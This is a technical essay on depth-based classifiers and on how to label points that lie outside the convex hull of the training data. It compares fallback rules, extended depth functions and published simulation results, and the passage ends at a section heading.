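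Some evidence suggests that the gap between a point and the hull contains useful information. When Yousefzadeh and Mollick replaced each CIFAR-10 test image with the closest point of the hull, a trained network's accuracy dropped from above 90% to 33%. The change often removed parts of the object itself. The distance to each class's hull can also be very informative, even when membership is not. Yousefzadeh cites an earlier result on MNIST in which assigning each digit to the class with the nearest hull, in a space of 100 features, gave the right label more than 98.5% of the time.

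The 33% can also be read as evidence against using the hull as a boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. The replacement images lie on the hull's surface, so they count as inside, but they are blurry mixtures of a few dozen training photographs, and people would struggle to label them too. The network did badly on these images and well on natural images outside the hull, whereas it should do better inside a useful boundary.

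### The hull depends on the coordinates

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied most directly to Balestriero and colleagues in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepting their measurements but questioning the space in which they were made. The networks in the study, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, had 128 features in the last hidden layer. Bonnasse-Gahot compressed these features with an autoencoder, a second network that reduces its input to a few numbers and then reconstructs it, and fed the reconstructed features back into the classifier. Four to eight numbers were enough to keep the classifier's accuracy, and in those compressed spaces almost all the test images lay inside the hull of the training images.

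This is a good objection, but it does not establish that networks "really" interpolate. With 16 numbers per image instead of 8, only about half the test images were inside the hull, and the classifier was no less accurate. Whether a point is inside depends on the coordinates, because a curved transformation does not preserve convex hulls. For example, half past three is inside the hull of the hourly readings when the time of day is recorded as a number from 0 to 24, but outside it when the time is recorded as a point on a circle.

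In the 16-dimensional case, where test images fell both inside and outside the hull, Bonnasse-Gahot used hull membership and distance to the training data together to predict whether a network would classify an image correctly. Distance was the main predictor. Membership sometimes helped, but not reliably across networks and datasets. Networks made more errors on images far from any training image, even inside the hull, and usually classified images correctly when they were just outside it but close to a training image. The networks were small and a few results for the weakest ones showed the opposite, so the finding may not apply to every modern system. Ord also stresses distance, and adds that models tend to fail badly on points away from the thin, curved region where natural data lie.

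Later work has mostly treated the dispute as one about definitions. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* says both accounts are probably right, because most predictions are close to interpolation along the curved region the data occupy but are extrapolation relative to the hull. That seems correct, and it leaves little reason to use the hull to measure how familiar an image is.

### Abstaining outside the hull

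For a system that has to decide when to abstain, how often new points fall outside the hull matters more than the dispute over the word "extrapolation". A rule that abstains on every outsider would have labelled only about 0.3% of the vowel data, although a simple nearest-neighbour classifier got all 990 cases right. On CIFAR-10 the rule would have labelled nothing, although the network was more than 90% accurate. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) draws the same conclusion for models of atoms and molecules, where a hull test in high dimension marks most points as out of distribution.

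A rule that rejects inputs outside the convex hull would catch foreign inputs, but only because it rejects nearly everything. Handwritten digits shown to a classifier of photographs may lie outside the hull, but so do the photographs it was built to classify.

The hull can be enlarged to include every point within a chosen distance of it. Zhu and Burer (2025), in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, describe this approach, which others proposed because the plain hull may be too strict in high dimension. On the CIFAR-10 measurements, admitting every test image would take a margin of about 3,500 units, roughly 70% of the average distance between two training images. A margin that large would mostly determine which points are admitted, so one might as well measure distance directly.

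Hulls are still useful in the setting that Zhu and Burer study. They use a trained model inside an optimisation problem, for example to choose a price. The optimiser tends to find inputs for which the model predicts a better result than is true, and restricting the search to a hull limits this. In their tests, a hull drawn around the inputs and outputs together usually led to smaller prediction errors at the chosen solution than other restrictions did. An optimiser can pick another input, so a strict boundary only rules out some good options. But a classifier can't choose its inputs, and with the same boundary it would falsely reject every ordinary input outside the hull.

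Abstaining on outsiders can still be reasonable when there are few features and many cases, as with the blood donors. Leaving out each training point in turn and counting those that fall outside the convex hull of the rest gives an advance estimate of how often the classifier would abstain. Abstaining may be practical if the rate is 3%, but at 58%, the median of the 50 tasks, most ordinary inputs would have to be handled another way.

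## Fallback classifiers for points with zero depth

A classifier that cannot label 58% of ordinary inputs needs a second rule that can label any point. Mozharovskyi and colleagues therefore first compute the depth of a new point in each of two classes. If both depths are positive, the boundary fitted in depth space determines the label. If only one is positive, they assign the point to that class. If both are zero, a fallback classifier labels the point from its original features.

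Apart from random assignment, every fallback described here is a complete classifier that could label all the points by itself. Computing depths is worth the extra work only if a depth-based classifier labels the insiders better than the fallback would, so the natural baseline is the fallback used alone.

### The rules and their assumptions

Several fallbacks measure how far a point is from the mean of a class in units of that class's spread. If class $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_i$, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

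$$d_i^2(z) = (z-\mu_i)^\top \Sigma_i^{-1} (z-\mu_i).$$

Quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA) assumes that each class is Gaussian with its own covariance matrix. It picks the class with the largest value of

$$\log \pi_i - \tfrac12 \log|\Sigma_i| - \tfrac12 d_i^2(z),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the share of inputs that belong to class $i$, usually estimated from the training sample. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) assumes in addition that all classes have the same covariance matrix. The determinant and the quadratic terms in $z$ then cancel when one compares classes, which leaves a flat boundary. LDA is optimal for Gaussian classes that differ only in location, and more generally for equally common classes with single-peaked elliptical distributions of the same shape.

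QDA estimates more parameters than LDA, which can make it much less accurate. On one task with data from liver patients, QDA misclassified 63% of cases, compared with 25% for LDA. Mozharovskyi and colleagues attribute such gaps to poor estimates of the smaller class's covariance matrix.

The maximum Mahalanobis depth rule converts the same distance into a depth, $1/(1+d_i^2(z))$, and picks the class with the largest $\pi_i/(1+d_i^2(z))$. It assumes elliptical classes but, unlike QDA, has no determinant term to correct for differences in spread. Outliers can distort the mean and covariance matrix, so a robust version estimates them from the 75% of a class's points whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant.

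The nearest-neighbour rule takes a majority vote among the $k$ closest training points. It assumes nothing about the shape of the classes, but it does assume that a point tends to share its neighbours' label, even when the point is an outsider and those neighbours may be far away. The result also depends on the choice of distance. Mozharovskyi and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance based on the pooled data, so changing a feature's units has no effect.

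Their own addition is a simplified support vector machine. A support vector machine looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. With a Gaussian kernel, it labels a point by the sign of

$$f(z) = b + \sum_i \lambda_i y_i \exp(-\gamma \|z - x_i\|^2),$$

where $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the class of training point $x_i$. Training sets the constant $b$ and the weights $\lambda_i \ge 0$, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly the influence of a training point fades with distance. Users normally have to tune both $\gamma$ and an upper limit on the weights, which lets the machine tolerate some training errors. The simplified version first removes every training point that the depth classifier gets wrong. It then needs no upper limit, and it uses the smallest $\gamma$ that separates the remaining points without error. The effect is to extend the depth classifier's boundary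 beyond the hulls. One weakness is that in exact arithmetic a Gaussian kernel can separate any distinct points whatever the value of $\gamma$, so the smallest $\gamma$ that works in practice depends on the numerical precision of the software.

Finally, one can assign outsiders at random, either with equal probability or in proportion to class size, though this is useful mainly as a baseline. *Depth-Based Classification and Calculation of Data Depth* (Pokotylo, Mozharovskyi and colleagues, 2024), the manual for the ddalpha package, lists all these fallbacks except the simplified support vector machine, and gives LDA as the default.

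### Two rules applied to the points 6 and 14

In the earlier example, class A consists of the values 1 to 5 and class B of 7 to 11, and the points 6 and 14 have zero depth in both. The class means are 3 and 9, and each class has a variance of 2.5. With equally common classes, LDA gives

$$\log \frac{P(B \mid z)}{P(A \mid z)} = \frac{9-3}{2.5}\,(z-6) = 2.4\,(z-6).$$

At 14 this is 19.2, or odds of about 200 million to one in favour of B. At 6 it is exactly zero.

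The nearest-neighbour rule with $k=1$ gives the same results. It assigns 14 to B because the closest training point is 11, and it leaves 6 tied because 5 and 7 are each one unit away. Both rules therefore classify only 14, the point most people would find easy. The enormous odds for 14 should not be taken literally, since they depend on both classes being Gaussian with the same variance, and ten training points are far too few to establish that.

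### Fifty real tasks

Mozharovskyi and colleagues compared fourteen classifiers on the 50 two-class tasks described earlier. They removed one case at a time, trained on the rest and classified the removed case. They approximated Tukey depth with 10,000 random directions. The last column of the table shows the number of tasks on which a classifier was at least as accurate as the best of the traditional rules LDA, QDA and nearest neighbours.

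| Main classifier | Fallback | Average error (%) | Tasks matching or beating the best traditional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | None needed | 16.79 | 26 |
| QDA | None needed | 18.10 | 18 |
| Nearest neighbours | None needed | 18.00 | 21 |
| Random Tukey depth | LDA | 16.58 | 19 |
| Random Tukey depth | Nearest neighbours | 17.16 | 15 |
| Random Tukey depth | Robust Mahalanobis depth | 17.22 | 16 |
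| Random Tukey depth | Simplified support vector machine | 17.38 | 19 |
| Random Tukey depth | Ordinary Mahalanobis depth | 19.52 | 10 |
| Spatial depth, ordinary | None needed | 15.79 | 26 |
| Spatial depth, robust | None needed | 17.63 | 15 |
| Mahalanobis depth, ordinary | None needed | 16.02 | 24 |
| Mahalanobis depth, robust | None needed | 17.43 | 21 |
| Projection depth, 100,000 directions | None needed | 17.51 | 18 |
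| Projection depth, 10,000 directions | None needed | 18.39 | 11 |

Random Tukey depth with LDA as the fallback did 0.21 percentage points better on average than LDA alone, but I would not read much into a difference this small.

 

LDA alone made fewer errors on 20 tasks, the combination made fewer on 16, and they tied on 14. The combination has the lower average error rate because of large gains on a few tasks. Its error rate was 18.0% instead of 28.9% on a task about social mobility, and 53.3% instead of 64.2% on one about lung cancer patients, though 53.3% is still worse than random guessing. If either task were left out, LDA alone would have the lower average. The social mobility result is the better evidence for depth, because only 15% of those cases are outsiders and the combination did about equally well with any of the five fallbacks.

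Spatial depth, which produces no outsiders, had the lowest average error. No classifier did better on average than the best traditional rule for each task, but that is a demanding standard because the best rule is chosen after the errors are known.

The choice of fallback mattered more than the choice between LDA and the combination. On a task with crime data from 47 US states, the simplified support vector machine led to one error, nearest neighbours to three, LDA to eight and ordinary Mahalanobis depth to 23. But on a task with blood plasma data, the support vector machine led to an error rate of 25%, against 15% to 17% for the other four fallbacks.

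Mozharovskyi and colleagues blame outliers for the poor results of ordinary Mahalanobis depth as a fallback. Outliers can explain only part of this, because the ordinary version did better than the robust one as the main depth. Lange and colleagues, who used zonoid depth, found the ordinary version to be the better fallback on five of six datasets. The 50-task study found the reverse on one of those five, a biomedical dataset. A ranking of fallbacks from one study may therefore not hold in another, even on the same data.

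### When nearly every point is an outsider

Six of the 50 tasks consist entirely of outsiders. With exact Tukey depth, every test point in these tasks goes to the fallback, so the results measure only the fallback. Each training point has a depth of $1/n$ in its own class, where $n$ is the size of that class, and zero in the other. Any rising line through the origin of the DD-plot therefore separates the training points perfectly. Training the depth classifier achieves nothing, because the choice of line has no effect on new points.

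This also undermines the simplified support vector machine. If the depth classifier makes no training errors, there are no points to remove, and the machine has to fit every training case, including unusual ones. That may explain its result on the plasma data, where 98% of the points are outsiders.

The published error rates suggest that random Tukey depth behaves differently from exact depth. All 270 cases in the heart disease data are outsiders, so with exact depth the combination would make the same 44 errors as LDA alone, but it made 61. The most likely explanation is that the random depth was positive for at least 17 patients whose true depth was zero, so the depth classifier labelled them instead of LDA. Across the six tasks with 100% outsiders, LDA alone did better than the combination on four and equally well on two.

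In a task that compares two varieties of wine, nearest neighbours alone misclassified 23.5% of the wines, while random Tukey depth with a nearest-neighbour fallback misclassified 2.5%. Most of the improvement probably came from rescaling the features. All of these wines are outsiders too, so the fallback classified every one of them. It used Mahalanobis distance, which nearest neighbours alone did not.

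### Errors on outsiders alone

An error rate averaged over all points mixes the errors of the main classifier with those of the fallback. Pokotylo and colleagues separated the two in simulations by scoring the fallbacks only on outsiders. *Generalization of the simplicial depth* (2019) also reports separate error rates for outsiders.

Pokotylo and colleagues drew two classes of equal size with two features. The classes had the same shape and spread, but one was centred at (0, 0) and the other at (1, 1). The distributions ranged from Gaussian to Cauchy, which has such heavy tails that its mean and variance do not exist. Training samples ranged from 24 to 1,000 points.

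With Cauchy data, no fallback did significantly better than random assignment. With lighter tails, the fallbacks improved and LDA had the lowest error rates, though the differences among fallbacks became negligible as the training sample grew. LDA's lead is partly a result of the design, because the classes differ only in location, as LDA assumes. These simulations therefore can't show how LDA would do when the classes differ in shape or spread.

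To explain the Cauchy result, the table gives the probability that a point belongs to the class centred at (1, 1), calculated from the true distributions.

| Point | Gaussian classes | Cauchy classes |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 98.9% | 65% |
| (50, 50) | Almost 100% | 51.5% |

Far from the centres, Gaussian classes become easier to tell apart, at least in this direction, but Cauchy classes become nearly indistinguishable. Even someone who knew the true distributions could do little better than guess at random for the most distant Cauchy points. Mozharovskyi and colleagues expected outsiders to be easier to classify than insiders, so that a simple rule such as LDA could handle them. This is reasonable for classes with light tails, but wrong for those with heavy tails, such as the Cauchy.

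### How many random directions to use

Using more random directions makes the depths more accurate and reveals more outsiders, so the number of directions controls how many points each classifier labels.

Lange and colleagues show how much this can matter with a dataset of image segments that has ten features. Zonoid depth, which detects every outsider, was zero in both classes for about 86% of the points. They assigned these points at random and misclassified 43.6% of all points, close to the 43% expected from random assignment alone. With random Tukey depth, only about 11% of the points counted as outsiders, and the DD-classifier had an error rate of 14.0%.

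Hiding outsiders helped there because the fallback would have labelled them at random. On the heart disease data it apparently did harm, because the fallback was LDA, which would have labelled the hidden outsiders better. It therefore makes sense to choose the number of directions and the fallback together, by testing combinations on held-out data.

No general formula gives the right number of directions. Mozharovskyi and colleagues expect a small number to be enough for symmetric data and a larger one to be necessary for data with more features, asymmetry or outliers. They cite simulations in *DDα-classification of asymmetric and fat-tailed data* (Lange, Mosler and Mozharovskyi, 2014), which compared random Tukey depth with zonoid depth. Their 50-task study doesn't test their claim that a moderate number works best, because it used the same number for Tukey depth throughout. For projection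 depth, increasing the number from 10,000 to 100,000 lowered the average error from 18.39% to 17.51%. Projection depth has no outsiders, however, so this result shows only the benefit of approximating depth more accurately, not the disadvantage of relying more on the fallback.

### When to trust a fallback

Leaving out one training point at a time gives a partial check on a fallback classifier. Comparing the fallback's label with the true one whenever the removed point is an outsider gives an estimate of the error rate on future outsiders from the same source. The estimate is least precise where outsiders are rare. The blood donor data contain only about 22, so if a fallback got five wrong, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 45%. The heart disease data provide 270 outsiders, but they leave almost no points for the depth classifier to label.

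The check also provides no evidence about points much farther out than any in the sample. Their labels depend on the fallback's assumptions. Suppose the values of class B were 8.6, 8.8, 9, 9.2 and 9.4, with class A unchanged. LDA and nearest neighbours would still assign the point 14 to B, which is closer. QDA and maximum Mahalanobis depth would assign it to A, because 14 is about 16 standard deviations from the mean of B but only 7 from the mean of A. All four rules would make no leave-one-out errors on these ten training points, so the check gives no reason to prefer either label. Someone who knows what the numbers measure might have a reason, for example if a physical limit keeps class B within a narrow range.

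The simplified support vector machine has a different problem. It gives all sufficiently distant points the same label, whatever their direction, because every term in the sum for $f(z)$ shrinks to zero as $z$ moves away from the data, leaving only the constant $b$. Depth has a similar defect, which is why a fallback is used.

Einmahl, Li and Liu point out that sample Tukey depth can also be a poor estimate where it is positive but very small, because there are few data nearby. The two-stage procedure still relies entirely on depth for a point with a depth of $1/n$ in one class, and ignores depth once it reaches zero.

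The ddalpha package can train several fallbacks at once, so it is easy to compare their labels for an outsider. If the labels differ, as they do for 14 when class B is narrow, the choice between them depends on assumptions that may not be testable with the data, and abstaining may be wiser. Agreement is limited evidence that the label is right, because every fallback chooses among the known classes, and all of them will be wrong if the point belongs to a new one.

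## Depth functions that stay positive outside the hull

With a fallback, the classification method changes abruptly at the edge of the hulls. The alternative is to use a depth that stays positive outside them, so that one rule can label both outsiders and insiders. Some depths already have this property, and statisticians have modified several others to have it.

### Mahalanobis, spatial and projection depth

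Mahalanobis depth, which appeared earlier as a fallback, is $D_M(z) = 1/(1 + d_M^2(z))$, where $d_M$ is the Mahalanobis distance from the class mean. It is positive at every finite distance and quick to compute, but its contours are ellipses whatever the shape of the data.

Spatial depth draws an arrow of length 1 from each data point towards $z$, averages the arrows and subtracts the length of the average from 1:

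$$D_{sp}(z) = 1 - \Big\| \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \frac{\Sigma^{-1/2}(z - x_i)}{\|\Sigma^{-1/2}(z - x_i)\|} \Big\|.$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ rescales the data to have the same spread in every direction, and a data point equal to $z$ contributes zero. When $z$ is near the centre, the arrows from the data points to $z$ cancel out. When $z$ is far away, they point in nearly but not exactly the same direction, so a little depth remains. Mozharovskyi and colleagues describe this depth as positive everywhere, except that with a single feature, all the arrows towards an outside point are identical and the depth is zero. Pokotylo and colleagues note that spatial depth coincides with Tukey depth when there is only one feature.

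Projection depth looks for the direction in which $z$ is most extreme. In each direction $u$ it measures the distance of $z$ from the median, in units of the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the data from their own median:

$$D_P(z) = \Big(1 + \max_{\|u\|=1} \frac{|\langle u, z\rangle - \mathrm{med}_u|}{\mathrm{MAD}_u}\Big)^{-1}.$$

The table shows the three depths for the earlier example, where class A contains the values 1 to 5 and class B contains 7 to 11. The last column uses the data with the earlier typing error, which turned the 5 in class A into 50.

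| Depth | 6 in A and in B | 14 in A | 14 in B | 14 in A after the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| Spatial | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Projection | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

Mahalanobis and projection depth both place 14 deeper in B and leave 6 tied between A and B. The typing error moves the mean of A to 12 and inflates its variance, so 14 becomes almost the most typical member of A by Mahalanobis depth. Projection depth does not change, because the error affects neither the median nor the MAD. The robust estimates described earlier can protect Mahalanobis depth from such errors and also make spatial depth less sensitive to them.

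Projection depth handles lopsided data badly because it uses the same MAD on both sides of the median. In a class with the values 0, 1, 2, 6 and 12, the points −4 and 8 have the same depth, 1/4, although 8 lies among the data and −4 lies outside. Exact computation also soon becomes intractable as the sample and the number of features grow, so users search over random directions instead. Pokotylo and colleagues used 10,000 directions for each sample of 1,000 points in their timings. As with random Tukey depth, this search can overestimate the depth but never underestimate it.

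Spatial depth follows the shape of the data a little better than Mahalanobis depth, but this advantage disappears far from the data. At a large Mahalanobis distance $r$ in $d$ dimensions, a short calculation gives

$$D_{sp}(z) \approx \frac{d-1}{2r^2}, \qquad D_M(z) \approx \frac{1}{r^2}.$$

For a distant outsider, spatial depth and Mahalanobis depth differ only by a constant factor, which is the same for every class. Choosing the class with the highest depth therefore gives the same label with either measure, except when the classes are nearly tied.

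### Two combinations

Mosler and Hoberg proposed an early repair in 2006. As *Generalization of the simplicial depth* explains, they kept zonoid depth for insiders and used Mahalanobis depth for outsiders. One can do this by taking the larger of the two after scaling the second down:

$$D(z) = \max\{D_Z(z),\; c\,D_M(z)\}.$$

Zonoid depth is at least $1/n$ everywhere in the hull, and Mahalanobis depth is at most 1. So with $c = 1/n$, the combination equals zonoid depth inside the hull and scaled Mahalanobis depth outside. The point 14 has a combined depth of 0.004 in A and 0.018 in B.

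This in effect moves the Mahalanobis fallback into depth space. The only real difference is that the boundary fitted to the training points now also labels outsiders. But every training point has a depth of at least $1/n$ in its own class, and every outsider has a depth below $1/n$ in both classes, so the boundary has to extend into a corner of the DD-plot that contains no training data.

Paindaveine and Van Bever, in *Nonparametrically consistent depth-based classifiers*, use depth to choose neighbours. To classify $z$, they add the mirror image $2z - x_i$ of every training point $x_i$. The enlarged sample is symmetric about $z$, so $z$ is its deepest point even if it lies far outside the original data. They then rank the training points by depth in the enlarged sample and take a majority vote among the $k$ deepest.

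For $z = 14$, the mirror images run from 17 to 27. The deepest training point is 11, followed by 10 and 9, so the vote goes to B for any $k$ up to 9. With one feature, this is the ordinary nearest-neighbour order. With more features, the neighbourhoods adapt to the shape of the data, and changing the units does not affect them. But each new input requires a new enlarged sample and a new set of depths. With many features and a modest sample, many training points may be corners of the enlarged hull, and Tukey depth cannot rank them against each other.

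### Extending Tukey depth into the tail

A point outside the hull has zero Tukey depth in the sample, but its depth in the underlying distribution may be positive. In *Bridging centrality and extremity*, Einmahl, Li and Liu (2015) estimate the underlying depth using extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events rarer than any in the sample.

They project the data onto a direction $u$ and find the value $t$ that only $k$ of the $n$ projected points exceed. Up to $t$ they count points as usual. Beyond it, they estimate the share of the distribution past $w$ as

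$$\hat p_u(w) = \frac{k}{n}\Big(\frac{w}{t}\Big)^{-\hat\alpha}.$$

The tail index $\hat\alpha$ measures how quickly the data thin out. It is estimated once, from the data points' distances from the origin, and used in every direction. The refined depth of $z$ is the smallest tail-probability estimate over all directions.

The Cauchy distribution has a tail index of 1, and 15% of its probability lies beyond 1.96. With $n = 500$ and $k = 75$, the formula gives a probability of about 0.00029 beyond 1,000, close to the true 0.00032, although most samples of that size contain no value so large. With 75 points in the tail, an estimated tail index of 1.2 is quite possible, and it would lower the result to 0.00008, about a quarter of the true probability.

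The formula assumes that the tails follow a power law. Under that assumption, Einmahl and colleagues prove that the ratio of the refined depth to the true depth approaches 1 as the sample grows, uniformly over a region much larger than the hull. They use the ratio because both depths are close to zero in the tail, so the difference would be tiny even for a useless estimate.

*Generalization of the simplicial depth* (Francisci, Nieto-Reyes and Agostinelli) raises several objections to the refined depth. The assumption behind it excludes common distributions such as the normal and the uniform, and users can't easily check it. The refined depth changes under some linear maps that leave Tukey depth unchanged. The user must also choose how much of the tail to replace, and small samples give poor tail estimates.

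The 2015 paper had already partly addressed two of these points. The refined depth is approximately invariant in large samples, and a statistical test exists for the power-law condition. The paper also shows that the condition allows extreme contours of almost any shape, so it is less restrictive than assuming elliptical classes. But normal distributions don't meet the condition, because their tails are thinner than any power law, and the objection about small samples still applies.

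### Illumination depth

Nagy and Dvořák (2019), in *Illumination depth*, measure how much a central region has to grow to reach a point. They take the region $R$ in which Tukey depth is at least some level $\alpha$, add $z$, and compute the volume of the hull of the two together relative to the volume of $R$:

$$I(z) = \frac{\mathrm{vol}(\mathrm{conv}(R \cup \{z\}))}{\mathrm{vol}(R)}.$$

This ratio is 1 inside the region and grows without limit outside it, so a low value means a point is central. The full illumination depth pairs Tukey depth with this ratio.

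With $\alpha = 2/5$, the central region of class B runs from 8 to 10 and that of class A from 2 to 4. To reach 14, B's region has to grow from length 2 to length 6, a ratio of 3, and A's from length 2 to length 12, a ratio of 6. The ratio for B is smaller, so 14 belongs with B. The typing error leaves these ratios unchanged because the central region of A stays the same. In general, bad values can move the region arbitrarily far only if they make up a fraction of about $\alpha$ of the data. For symmetric distributions, this holds for $\alpha$ up to one third.

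For elliptical distributions, the ratio is a known function of the Mahalanobis distance, so Nagy and Dvořák use it to build a robust version of QDA. In one test they drew 500 training points from each of two normal distributions in the plane, the second centred at (4, 4) and twice as spread out as the first. They added stray points near (40, 40) to the first class, then classified new points outside both hulls. They repeated the test with a heavy-tailed distribution. The table gives the average error rates on outsiders over 100 repetitions.

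| Distribution | Stray points | Illumination | QDA | Refined Tukey depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | 3.4% | 3.3% | 20.2% |
| Normal | 1% | 3.5% | 5.5% | 50.6% |
| Normal | 10% | 3.6% | 9.2% | 54.1% |
| Heavy-tailed | None | 15.5% | 18.4% | 24.0% |
| Heavy-tailed | 1% | 17.9% | 23.8% | 52.7% |
| Heavy-tailed | 10% | 20.2% | 26.6% | 74.2% |

Rows with different shares of stray points are not strictly comparable, because stray points stretch the hull and change which test points count as outsiders. With clean normal data, illumination is no better than ordinary QDA, so its main benefit is robustness. Nagy and Dvořák blame the refined depth's errors on poor estimates of the tail index. Normal data violate the refined depth's assumption, so the heavy-tailed rows are the fairer test. But in those rows the illumination method had an advantage, because the experimenters gave it the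 true shape of the distribution.

Illumination also ranks points that tie under Tukey depth. In samples of 1,000 normally distributed points with five features, an average of 107 points were corners of the hull and shared the lowest positive Tukey depth. The illumination ranking of these points had a correlation of 0.92 with their true order.

Computing time limits the method to a few features. For 500 points, finding one central region took 0.3 seconds with two features, 10 seconds with three and 20 hours with four.

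### Stretching the simplices

To extend simplicial depth beyond the hull, Francisci and colleagues stretch every simplex about its centre by a factor $\sigma > 1$ and count how many of the stretched simplices contain the point. In $d$ dimensions, a corner $x_i$ of a simplex moves to

$$y_i = \sigma x_i + \frac{1-\sigma}{d+1}\sum_{j=1}^{d+1} x_j.$$

On a line the simplices are intervals. With $\sigma = 3$, the interval from $a$ to $b$ stretches to run from $2a - b$ to $2b - a$. Pairs of values from B span ten intervals, and two of these contain 14 after stretching: 7 to 11 becomes 3 to 15, and 8 to 11 becomes 5 to 14. No stretched interval from A extends past 9. The depths of 14 are therefore (0, 0.2), and the classifier can assign it to B. The depths of 6 are (0.6, 0.6), so it remains tied.

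This version is no more robust than the original at the edge. After the typing error, all four intervals that end at 50 contain 14, so the depth of 14 in A rises to 0.4 and its label flips.

Stretching only moves the boundary where depth becomes zero. With $\sigma = 3$, the point 16 again has zero depth in both classes. Francisci and colleagues regard this as harmless, because one can always choose a larger $\sigma$. They recommend the smallest value that gives every point to be classified a positive depth in at least one class. For 16 that is 3.5, but for a point at 1,000 it is about 496. At that setting every stretched interval covers all ten training points, which then have depth 1 in both classes. One extreme input would therefore prevent the classifier from telling A from B, even for ordinary inputs. Using the stretched depth only for outsiders would avoid this, but the stretched depth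 would then be a fallback classifier.

Stretching can also move the deepest point away from the centre. If the data form two equal clusters, points inside a cluster may be deeper than the midpoint between the clusters. A second version avoids this for symmetric distributions by stretching the distribution instead of each simplex, which makes the corners of each simplex independent of each other. Its fastest estimate performed worse in simulations and was more sensitive to the choice of $\sigma$.

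### The simulations by Francisci and colleagues

The main simulations used two features and 500 training points per class. The classes were normal or heavy-tailed and differed in location, scale (by a factor of three) or both. Francisci and colleagues drew 5,000 test points, fitted a straight line in the DD-plot and repeated this 100 times. The table gives the average error rates on outsiders, in percent. For the refined Tukey depth, it shows the best of ten settings.

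| Classes | Ordinary simplicial depth | Stretched, σ = 1.5 | Stretched, σ = 3 | Refined Tukey depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, location | 51 | 7 | 5 | 23 |
| Normal, scale | 50 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Normal, both | 50 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Heavy-tailed, location | 49 | 11 | 5 | 5 |
| Heavy-tailed, scale | 49 | 7 | 1 | 10 |
| Heavy-tailed, both | 49 | 19 | 12 | 11 |

The zeros are less impressive than they look, because when one normal class is three times as wide as the other, nearly every point outside both hulls comes from the wide class. A rule that gave every outsider that label would do equally well. The stretched depth has its clearest advantage when normal classes differ only in location. When the tails are heavy, as the refined depth assumes, the two methods perform about equally in two of the three cases.

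The overall error rate fell only from 9% to 8% for normal classes that differ in location, and stayed at 17% for those that differ in scale. Outsiders are rare in this design. Einmahl and colleagues put the chance that a new normal point falls outside the hull of 500 others at 2.1% in two dimensions. The outsider problem is most serious with many features, but simplicial depth also requires the most computation there. A class of 500 points has about 21 million simplices with two features and roughly $6 \times 10^{26}$ with thirteen. One can sample simplices at random, but these simulations don't show how well that works with many features.

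In this design, the choice of $\sigma$ mattered little above 2 or 3. With a straight line as the boundary in the DD-plot, error rates on outsiders hardly changed even at $\sigma = 100{,}000$, but with a polynomial boundary they rose from 5% to 14% for heavy-tailed classes that differ in location.

A one-dimensional test shows more clearly what determines the best enlargement factor. The training classes were uniform on the intervals from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2. The test points came from the gap between them, and each belonged to the class on its side of zero. Ordinary simplicial depth was wrong about half the time. The best factor was about 3.28 with 100 training points per class and 3.02 with 1,000. Stretching the interval from −2 to −1 threefold about its centre gives −3 to 0, which covers exactly its half of the gap. A sample spans slightly less than the whole interval, so it needs a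 slightly larger factor. The best factor therefore depends on the width of the gap.

### Depth as the loss of a classifier

*Data Depth as a Risk* (2025) generalises its description of Tukey depth as the error of a linear classifier. It replaces the error count with a smoother loss $\ell$ and allows other families of classifiers:

$$D(z) = \min_f \Big[\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i \ell(f(x_i), +1) + \frac12\,\ell(f(z), -1)\Big].$$

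A sufficiently flexible classifier can separate any point from the rest, which would make the depth zero everywhere. Even logistic regression, a linear method, has this problem outside the hull. Once a flat boundary separates $z$ from the data, scaling up the weights brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. The paper therefore penalizes large weights when fitting the classifier. This keeps the weights finite, and the logistic loss is positive for finite weights, so the depth is positive too.

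Because of the penalty, however, the score depends on the units of measurement, unlike Tukey depth. A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel can recognise two separate clusters as central, which Tukey depth cannot, but like the simplified version used as a fallback, it treats all very distant points nearly alike.

The experiments tested anomaly detection, not the labelling of outsiders. The support vector version scored best on four of nine datasets, and a standard method based on local density scored best on three. Logistic regression and support vector machines have the advantage of remaining practical with many features, although each new point requires its own optimisation.

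### Distance in units of spread

Most of these depths are assumed to stay the same when a class and the point being measured are rescaled and shifted together, which matters far from the data. The narrow version of class B, with the values 8.6, 8.8, 9, 9.2 and 9.4, is a copy of class A shrunk to a fifth of its size and shifted. The same change moves 28 to 14, so 14 must have the same depth in the narrow class B as 28 has in class A. If depth also never rises with distance from the centre, 28 cannot be deeper in A than 14 is.

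Any depth that meets these two conditions therefore makes 14 at least as deep in A as in B, even though the nearest value of B is about half as far away as the nearest value of A. Projection depth and illumination both assign 14 to A, as Mahalanobis depth did in the earlier comparison of fallbacks. Stretched simplices from A reach 14 at an enlargement of 5.5, and those from B at 12.5. The mirror-image rule of Paindaveine and Van Bever still assigns 14 to B, because it ranks the training points of both classes together.

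The fallbacks assigned different labels to 14, so comparing them shows a user that the label is doubtful, while a single positive depth gives only the label A.

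## What other classifiers report far from their training data

A depth-based classifier gives an outsider zero depth in every class, so the tie is at least visible. Most other classifiers return a full set of class probabilities for any input, however far it lies from the training data. Bayes' rule gives the probability of class $k$ at input $x$ as

$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{\pi_k\, p_k(x)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, p_j(x)},$$

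where $p_k$ is the density of class $k$ and $\pi_k$ is again its share of the inputs. Outside the support of every class, this is the same 0/0 as for the picture of a shoe, so the data do not determine the probabilities. They come instead from the form of the classifier, such as the kernel or activation function that its designers chose.

### Two curves that agree on the data

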